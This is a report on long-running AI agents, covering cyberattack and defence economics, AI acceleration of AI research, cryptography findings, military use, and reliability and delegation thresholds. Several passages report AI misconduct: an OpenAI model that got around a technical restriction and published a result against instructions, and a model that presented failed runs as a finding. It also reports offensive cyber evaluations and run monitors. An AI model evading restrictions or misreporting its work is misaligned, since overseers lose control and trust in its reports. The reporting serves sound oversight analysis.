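The last column assumes that the targets are chosen at random. Even then, its figures can be wrong if the targets all use the same well-secured product. Still, the table shows why unreliable agents are more useful to criminals who will rob anyone than to spies who need the files of one particular ministry.

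The Zero Energy results look more like the bottom row than the top one, because each model either succeeded every time or failed every time. More attempts of the same kind might not have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, although Thesis9 notes that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have. An agent may also learn from its failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

Detection limits persistence in another way. Let $d$ be the chance that the defender notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding within $n$ attempts is then

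$$p\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\left[(1-p)(1-d)\right]^k$$

An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts if the defender never notices the failures. If the defender catches 5% of failures and locks the attacker out after the first one it catches, that chance falls to 66%. It falls to 36% if the defender catches 20% of failures, and to 18% if it catches 50%. In the last two cases, allowing more than 20 attempts adds almost nothing, because an attacker who hasn't succeeded by then has nearly always been locked out.

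Being detected costs an attacker money even if they move on to other targets. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. At that price, an agent that succeeded in 10% of its attempts would use $1,680 of computing per success. If defenders caught a fifth of its failed attempts, and each detection forced the attacker to spend $5,000 on new accounts and equipment, those replacements would add $9,000 per success. Better monitoring would therefore affect such an attacker much more than cheaper models would.

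### What agents do for defenders

Defenders can also use agents for long tasks. To repair a fault, an agent has to find it, confirm that it is real, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else. The owner of a system has advantages over an intruder in this work, such as permission to inspect all of it and often access to the source code.

The clearest measured results are in finding faults. Tests by Irregular measure whether models can discover unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Attackers can use this skill, but companies can also use it to find and repair faults in their own products before anyone exploits them.

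Repairs have increased as well. Martin reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in one month. These figures don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, because attackers might never have used some of the vulnerabilities.

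Many intrusions exploit configuration mistakes rather than faults in the software. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers had leading models search its own research platform for such mistakes. This is a good early use of agents, since an engineer can review the suspected mistakes before changing anything.

Letting agents act on what they find is harder. Chismon argues that defence often lacks a clear sign of success, and that defenders work on the live systems they are trying to protect. A faulty repair can cut off every employee who works from home, causing the disruption that the attacker wanted. He proposes judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By these criteria, an agent can safely summarise reports of new threats, but a person should approve a change to the main firewall.

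The more steps an intrusion takes, the more chances defenders have to detect it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the American security think tank CNAS, repeats the common view that defenders must secure everything while attackers need only succeed once. That is true of getting in, but the intruder must then complete a series of steps without being caught. If each of 32 steps had an independent 10% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 97%. The real figure may be much lower, because an agent that knows how to avoid one alert can often avoid all alerts of the same kind.

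Someone also has to act on an alert in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy was short enough to fit into a single night, so a company that reads its alerts each morning could have discovered the attack too late, whereas a team that responded within an hour would have had many chances to intervene. According to Martin, the NCSC finds that attackers' current harnesses are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be quieter.

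AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* covers joint work with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems and improve detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes the NCSC's plan for "red" agents that search for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against threats in real time, with each organisation controlling its own agents. But Chismon acknowledges that nobody has yet made autonomous defensive actions safe enough to rely on. AISI intends to add active defences to its ranges, which would directly test attacking agents against a defender who responds.

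### Who gains when both sides have agents?

Attackers will probably gain more than defenders in the short term, as Chismon expects, because they can use unreliable agents now, while defenders have to wait for reliable ones. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but unlikely to change their goals.

Slow patching could prolong the attackers' advantage. A published fix protects only those who install it, and it can help attackers work out what was wrong. If an organisation needs 30 days to install an update and attackers need ten days to exploit the fault it repairs, the organisation is exposed for 20 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days, even if the software company also found and fixed the fault sooner. More fixes also mean more updates to test and install.

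After the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in AI changes the risks for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the NCSC's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing fixes within hours. A company whose software updates automatically may already install fixes that quickly, but a hospital that has to test every update on old medical equipment can't, however good its agents are at finding faults.

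Access to the best models is unequal too, and for now this favours some defenders. OpenAI has a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer security requests, but it offers this version only to approved users and monitors their use of it. A large bank is more likely to get access than a small firm or a local council. RUSI, a British defence think tank, adds that defenders who need these tools may come to depend on the few companies that make them, which is a particular concern for governments and critical infrastructure.

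Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit how long approved defenders keep their lead. NIST, the American standards agency, found that the open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average and completed the range once in ten attempts. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in November. That model performs about as well on three better-protected ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

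AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi completed Doing Life, one of those ranges, in three runs and Mythos 5 in two, too few to show which is better. Neither model finished Zero Energy. Kimi refused none of the tasks. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall downloaded copies or restore safeguards that users remove.

In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, and its latest results suggest that the gap has roughly held. If it persists, models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could be freely available by mid-2027. Defenders with early access can use those months to find and fix vulnerabilities, but the fixes will help only the organisations that install them before then.

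## What do long-running agents change for military, intelligence and research power?

If agents can complete whole projects, a government or company can use computing power in place of experts it can't hire. The best evidence that this has begun comes from AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. Armed forces have announced agent programmes but have published little about how well the agents perform.

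### Computing power in place of experts

Suppose an intelligence agency has ten analysts who can trace how foreign companies evade sanctions, and each investigation takes one analyst 40 hours. A chatbot that answers their questions might cut this to 30 hours, so the agency could complete a third more investigations in the same time. But it still couldn't start another investigation until an analyst was free.

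Now suppose an agent does the whole investigation, an analyst spends four hours briefing it and checking the result, and half of the results are usable. Each usable investigation then takes eight hours of an analyst's time, and the agency completes five times as many. It can add computers in weeks, while training another analyst may take years.

The labour an agent saves depends on how long people spend briefing it and checking its work. Suppose an analyst could do a task alone in 40 hours, and the agent produces a usable result in half its attempts. If the analyst spends 20 hours briefing and checking each attempt, each usable result still takes 40 hours of the analyst's time on average, so the agency saves no labour. Computing power can therefore replace skilled labour most easily where people can recognise a good result much faster than they can produce one. AI research often meets this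 condition, because a researcher can test whether a change makes a model better.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR researchers studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

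Anthropic models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, which suggests that part of the acceleration is Anthropic catching up after a slow start. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the benchmarks.

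It is harder to tell how much of this was caused by AI. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) does not explain the acceleration. But METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. AI systems had also not yet done major, high-impact training tasks independently, so any speed-up came mostly from people working with agents.

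Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is plausible, and if true, knowing how to speed up research with agents is a competitive advantage.

Anthropic also had a financial interest in the outcome, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work but accepts free model access from the companies it evaluates.

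In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. A model's capabilities depend on *effective compute*, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the software $M$. Their growth rates add:

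$$g_{\text{total}} = g_M + g_C$$

Suppose software and training compute used to contribute equally, at one unit each. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the total from two units to four requires software to improve three times as fast.

Improving software takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, but she raises her central guess to about ten because researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner.

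Her result depends heavily on the starting figure. The table shows her calculation for several of METR's estimates, counting only the 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI and leaving out the adjustment for easy ideas.

| Measured acceleration | Acceleration due to AI | Implied increase in research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.08 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 2.7 times |
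| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.52 times | 16 times |

Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported. METR gave these reports little weight because they came from quick polls on the company's chat system.

A third estimate is based on the volume of code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. His calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be, which is doubtful when agents write so much of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

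### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People choose the intern's tasks, whereas the AI researcher would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

OpenAI's research division logged 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August, up from less than one in June. Kahn describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but the figure measures how long agents run rather than their output, as *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. An agent that spends an afternoon repeating a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time.

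Spending figures show that OpenAI is adding computing power to its researchers' labour. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the median researcher who uses coding agents now uses more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million respectively, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. Either the heaviest users have found far more work that agents can do, or they tolerate far more waste.

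The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers had more computing power by then, which would have raised the number even without better agents. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such measures. People still choose research priorities and decide which results to pursue and whether to deploy a system.

### Will the acceleration compound?

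Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

A simple model extends the earlier calculation. Let $L$ be research labour, including AI's, and $K$ the computing power available for experiments:

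$$g_M \propto \frac{L^{1/2}K^{1/2}}{M^{\beta}}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much harder each improvement becomes as software gets better. If doubling software efficiency $M$ also doubles AI's research labour while $K$ stays fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to $M^{1/2-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency makes progress 15% faster. If $\beta$ is 0.7, each doubling makes it 13% slower, and progress keeps slowing without more computers or people.

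The model may be too optimistic because it assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. A thousand copies of an agent may propose a thousand training runs when the company has only enough chips for ten. Someone then has to choose which ten to run, and OpenAI reported in November that agents' performance in AI research was still uneven. Pogorelec also describes how tasks that are hard to automate take up more of researchers' time as agents do the rest.

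METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence because its researchers saw far more than the public has. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot use it to estimate a parameter like $\beta$. He also reports that many observers had expected much less acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

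OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar call in an essay on 12 September. Most of the year covered by METR's data came before that essay, so the data don't show that Anthropic ignored his call.

### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They explain in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and emerged while researchers were testing unreleased models.

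A mathematical weakness in an encryption method can be much more valuable to an intelligence agency than an ordinary software fault. A software fault usually affects one product, and the maker can fix it. A weakness in the mathematics may expose every product that uses the method, even if the programmers made no mistakes, and the owners then have to replace the method.

The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American *post-quantum* standards, which rest on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates of discovery. Cloudflare's head, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed, told people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods. His advice, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography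 Advisory*, is a precaution and does not establish that both methods are broken.

The government's messages seemed to conflict. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive American networks and spies on foreign ones, called for the networks it protects to switch to post-quantum methods immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two messages, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

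They conflict less than the headlines suggested. In the passage Tsai reproduces, the NSA calls the discoveries a "significant threat" when combined with the existing danger from quantum computers, and warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. The threat can therefore be urgent even if a practical attack is years away. Suppose a foreign ministry's messages must each stay secret for ten years, and an attack becomes practical in five. An adversary who records a message today can read it five years too early. If the ministry takes two years to change its encryption, messages sent just before the change will be readable seven years too early.

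British officials also confirmed the discovery and saw no immediate threat. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the American government and the two companies then coordinated their statements on 5 December, after a week in which cryptocurrencies fell sharply and even security experts struggled to judge the danger.

The episode is strong evidence that AI can contribute to research with direct security value. It is weaker evidence about long-running agents, because the companies haven't revealed how much of the work the models did alone, how long it took or how many attempts failed.

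### Should companies slow this research?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her view is supported by the fact that two companies found weaknesses separately. But both have exceptional models and staff, so it's less clear how soon a weaker laboratory could do the same.

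The case for slowing down is that the research creates a secret somebody could steal. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is increasingly held privately by two companies and the officials they consult. People who must replace their encryption can't inspect the evidence, and an agency that both defends and spies has reasons both to publish a weakness and to keep it secret.

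Which side is right depends on timing. The research prevented a great deal of harm if an adversary would have found the same weakness in four years and early warning lets most organisations change their encryption in three, but it caused harm if the adversary steals the method next year. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, but most organisations have fewer engineers and older equipment. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that being able to replace any algorithm quickly matters more than trusting a particular one.

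Amodei's call for slower progress doesn't contradict the joint statement, because a company can slow its training of more capable models while still testing its existing ones for dangerous abilities. But the usefulness of those tests alone doesn't justify continuing to improve the models.

### Military planning and the use of force

The Pentagon began announcing agent programmes in 2025. In March, its Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a contract for Thunderforge, a prototype that uses agents to help military staff draft and compare plans, initially for the commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. In July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop agents for national security work. The announcements did not include success rates for the agents.

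Military planning has many dependent steps, so it could suit long-running agents. A plan to move a brigade has to match vehicles to ships, ships to ports, and fuel to the roads beyond them, and one closed port can disrupt every later step. An agent could rework such a plan many times in a night. A program can check whether there is enough fuel and whether the bridges are strong enough, but not whether the enemy will destroy a bridge. Only a war tests the whole plan, although exercises provide some feedback.

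Intelligence analysis has even slower feedback, and an adversary may plant false evidence. An agent could search years of shipping records and draft an assessment, but one early mistake about who owns a ship could distort the entire report. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra presented its own failed runs as a finding, and a mistake like that would be very dangerous in a report to a minister.

Producing a plan doesn't give an agent authority to use force, but the two can be hard to separate in practice. If an agent recommends 200 targets a day and one officer has to approve them in an eight-hour shift, the officer has less than two and a half minutes for each. Formally, a person makes every decision, but the officer has little time to find out whether the agent is wrong.

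The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it excludes cyber capabilities. Because the directive covers weapons, software that only recommends a target may fall outside it, even if an officer relies heavily on the recommendation.

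### American, Chinese and British positions

The United States puts the most emphasis on speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project to develop agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. In the strategy, Hegseth accepts the risks of "imperfect alignment" (AI that doesn't reliably do what its users intend) as smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was more cautious after the cryptography findings. In a statement quoted by Caputo and colleagues, he called on AI companies to act responsibly but also tied their cooperation to American leadership in the technology.

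China's official papers combine military ambition with calls for restraint. Its 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards "intelligentised" forms, in which AI plays a central part. In a 2021 paper for United Nations arms talks, China urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not restrict the use of agents to plan non-nuclear military operations.

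Britain wants to adopt AI quickly, but its 2022 defence policy rejects weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". The 2025 Strategic Defence Review calls for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons more quickly. Faster targeting makes it more important to define meaningful involvement, but the 2022 policy leaves that to be decided case by case.

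All three governments therefore endorse some form of human control while seeking faster military decisions. These declared positions are poor evidence of what any of them would do in a war.

### Could one side gain a decisive advantage?

The argument for a decisive advantage is that a small lead in AI could grow into a large one. A rival that stays six months behind falls further behind in capability as progress speeds up. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a six-month lead meant a horizon 1.8 times as long. At METR's latest pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the same lead means a horizon more than three times as long. If the leader's agents also speed up its research, its lead might grow beyond six months.

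This argument is weaker because AI capabilities spread quickly. Open models have stayed roughly four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, even as the closed ones improved quickly. Stolen models or a published method could shorten the delay further. A leader can protect its advantage by keeping its best models and methods private, but then fewer of its own defenders and allies can use them.

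Slow adoption also weakens the case for a general and lasting lead. If a new missile takes ten years to develop and three of those go to research and design, agents that double the speed of that part deliver the missile in eight and a half years, because manufacturing, testing and training take as long as before. A cryptographic discovery is an important exception, since an intelligence agency might use it within days while its targets need years to respond. Temporary advantages like this seem more likely than a general and lasting lead.

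Fear of falling behind can be dangerous even if nobody gains such a lead. Suppose a country that deploys unreliable agents before its rival gains 3 and the rival loses 3, while any country that deploys them has an expected loss of 2 from accidents. If both deploy, the advantages cancel out.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country waits | 0 | −3 |
| Country deploys | 1 | −2 |

Each country does better by deploying, whether or not its rival does. So both deploy and lose 2, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. An agreement to wait would help them, but it is hard to verify because agents are software, and inspectors can't count them as they count missiles.

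If the harm from accidents is 4 instead of 2, each country does better by waiting whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement. A government's temptation to deploy early therefore depends partly on how reliable it believes its agents are. A military that relies on a contractor's demonstration instead of testing the agents properly may underestimate the harm from accidents and join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

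## What can a deployed agent be trusted to do, and for how long?

How far to trust an agent depends on what happens when it fails. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten is useful for drafting a fix to an online shop's payment code, because a developer will review the draft, but it shouldn't deploy the fix by itself. No one has run enough trials to know whether even the best agents are reliable enough for work that lasts days and has irreversible effects.

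### What a success rate leaves out

Suppose a shop tests two agents on customers' orders, and each gets 80% right. The first handles every domestic order correctly and every foreign order wrongly, while the second has a one-in-five chance of getting any order wrong. The shop can avoid the first agent's errors by sending foreign orders to a person. It can't avoid the second agent's errors this way, because they could occur on any order.

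The success rate measures only competence. The shop also needs to know whether the agent gives the same result each time, whether it follows its instructions, and how much damage it does when it fails. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure these properties separately, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear reactors. To measure consistency, they run each task several times. If a share $q$ of the runs succeeds, the task scores $(2q-1)^2$, and the agent's consistency is the average score over its tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half of the time scores 0. The agent that fails only on foreign orders therefore scores 1 for consistency, while the other would score 0.36 over many runs.

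The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 web-browsing and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, five times each. The researchers also tested them with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many were sensitive to changes in wording, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

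After each task, the agent rated its own confidence. Newer models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its ratings don't help anyone find the 20% that failed. Models' ability to tell their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

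An AI judge also checked the customer-service runs for rule violations, such as changing a booking without authority. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and the average severity of violations. An agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes the most serious kind of harm (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average hides this difference.

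Their evidence comes from two tests, each run with one harness, and neither test involves days of work. Faulty answer keys can also distort the results. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, and removing them made the agents look better calibrated, because the keys had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong.

A newer test, from *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), offered agents a marshmallow at each of 20 steps. Taking it earned one point, and refusing until the end earned two. Across 84,540 runs on eight models, 17.6% gave in, about a third of them at the outset. Among the agents that gave in, those that used more reasoning words in their explanations contradicted themselves more often, but the correlation was tiny (0.04).

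The models were mostly small or old, and some prompts told the agent to play a child who craves marshmallows, so an agent that ate one was arguably following instructions. The test is more useful as a method than as a measure of today's agents.

### The delegation threshold

Let $V$ be the value of a success, $L$ the loss from a failure and $p$ the chance of success. Letting the agent act pays on average if

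$$pV - (1-p)L > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

If a success is worth $1,000 and a failure costs $9,000, the probability of success, $p$, must exceed 90% for the agent to produce a gain on average. At exactly 90%, one failure cancels the gains from nine successes.

The threshold can differ greatly between two uses of the same agent. Suppose 95% of an agent's payment repairs work, and each working repair is worth $1,000. If the agent puts its repairs straight into service, a bad one costs $49,000 in wrong refunds and lost customers. The threshold is then 98%, and the shop loses an average of $1,500 per repair. If the agent only drafts the repair, a bad draft wastes $100 when the developer rejects it, and the threshold is 9%.

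If each review costs $200 and the developer misses one bad repair in ten, the shop still gains about $500 per repair.

The rule assumes that the job would otherwise be left undone. If a person could do it for a net gain of $G$, the agent has to beat that gain, and the threshold rises to $(L+G)/(V+L)$. In the $9,000 example, a net gain of $400 from using a person raises the threshold from 90% to 94%.

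A required success rate also implies a maximum task length. For tasks where a success is worth $1,000, the table applies the three success-rate curves used earlier to the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November 2026.

| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Longest task at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 27 hours |
| $4,000 | 80% | 4.1 to 8.7 hours |
| $9,000 | 90% | 1.2 to 4.1 hours |
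| $99,000 | 99% | 84 seconds to 23 minutes |

The bottom row is little more than a guess because 99% horizons are so uncertain. All the rows are optimistic for ordinary work, which is harder to check than METR's tasks.

The rule requires the average loss, which is easy to misjudge from tests. Suppose two agents each fail 1% of their tasks. Every failure by the first costs $1,000. The second's failures are harmless, except for one in a thousand, which costs $10 million. The second agent's failures cost an average of $100 per task, compared with $10 for the first, but the second would look safer in almost any test. It has a 90% chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a $10 million failure.

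Averages are also a poor guide for anyone whom a single loss could ruin. If each job is profitable on average but has a one-in-1,000 chance of bankrupting a small firm, the firm has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 jobs.

### Why long tasks are hard to certify

Suppose a buyer wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a $0.99^n$ chance of completing $n$ independent runs without a failure. That chance drops below 5% at

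$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 299$$

So the buyer needs about 300 flawless runs. A single failure raises the number to 473.

A busy office could collect 300 cases of a one-minute decision in a day, but one agent doing week-long jobs would need almost six years to complete 300. Many copies of the agent can work at once, but somebody still has to find 300 realistic jobs and judge the results. If each job takes one working day to judge, an expert would need more than a year to judge them all. Running a single job 300 times would show only how reliable the agent is on that job.

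The runs also have to be independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board, so a thousand of their runs counted as far fewer than a thousand tests. The results apply only to the system that was tested. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a company may replace a model before it has finished testing it.

Testing the steps separately doesn't avoid the problem. For a 100-step job to fail less than 1% of the time, each step can fail no more than about once in 10,000 attempts. Confirming that rate takes about 30,000 trials of a step without a failure. Zhao's experiments also suggest that the same steps become harder inside a longer task.

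Aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Confirming this through testing alone would take three billion flawless hours, or about 340,000 years, so engineers rely on the structure of the system instead. As Rabanser and colleagues describe, American regulators require flight-critical software to run exactly the same way every time, and they model thousands of ways a nuclear reactor could fail.

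AI companies want to make similar arguments, known as *safety cases*, which give structured evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Nobody has a list of the ways a model may fail like the one engineers can write for a valve.

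### Short decisions in Utah

A medical trial in Utah shows that trust is easier to build when decisions are short and frequent. In autumn 2026, the state allowed an AI from Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it does not handle severe acne.

According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027.

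If the first 100 prescriptions contained no serious errors, the state could be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors was below 3%. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that limit would fall to about 0.6%. Each stage therefore provides evidence for the next within months rather than years.

Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. Even if the AI were wrong in every disagreement, 96% accuracy would meet the delegation threshold as long as a wrong prescription did less than 24 times as much harm as a right one did good. That is plausible for a mild cream, which a patient can stop using, but not for chemotherapy.

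In the later stages, reviewers find frequent errors much sooner than rare ones. If a physician samples 20 prescriptions a week and 10% of all prescriptions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in the first week is 88%. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 18%, and finding the first error takes more than five weeks on average. A reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation first may also agree with it too readily. Updating the model would make earlier results less relevant.

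Price is one reason to loosen review. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which would pay for very little of a physician's time. Utah's permission also may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, pointed out in an interview with ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

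### Limiting the damage

An agent's owner can meet the delegation threshold by lowering $L$ rather than raising $p$. If a refund limit cuts the worst loss from $9,000 to $1,000, an agent whose successes are worth $1,000 needs to succeed only half the time instead of nine times in ten.

| Control | Failure it limits | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Reaching data or systems outside the task | Work stalls when the agent needs access that nobody foresaw | Misuse of access the task requires, and holes in the barrier |
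| Spending limits | Endless loops and mistaken purchases | Runs can end just before they finish | Cheap but harmful actions, such as an email |
| Reversible actions | Lasting damage | Backups, working copies and delays | Leaked information, and anything other people have already acted on |
| Checkpoints | Errors that spread into later steps | A reviewer's time, and waiting | Harm between checks, and errors that the reviewer can't see |
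| A way to stop the run | Harm still in progress | Lost or half-finished work | Harm done before anyone notices |

Persistent agents are harder to keep within their permissions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one spent an hour getting around one and then published a result outside the company against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

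Checkpoints are most useful just before an action that nobody can undo. The agent in the shop could edit and test the code all night without a check, as long as a developer had to approve the release in the morning. But approving actions one at a time doesn't reveal their combined effect. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue.

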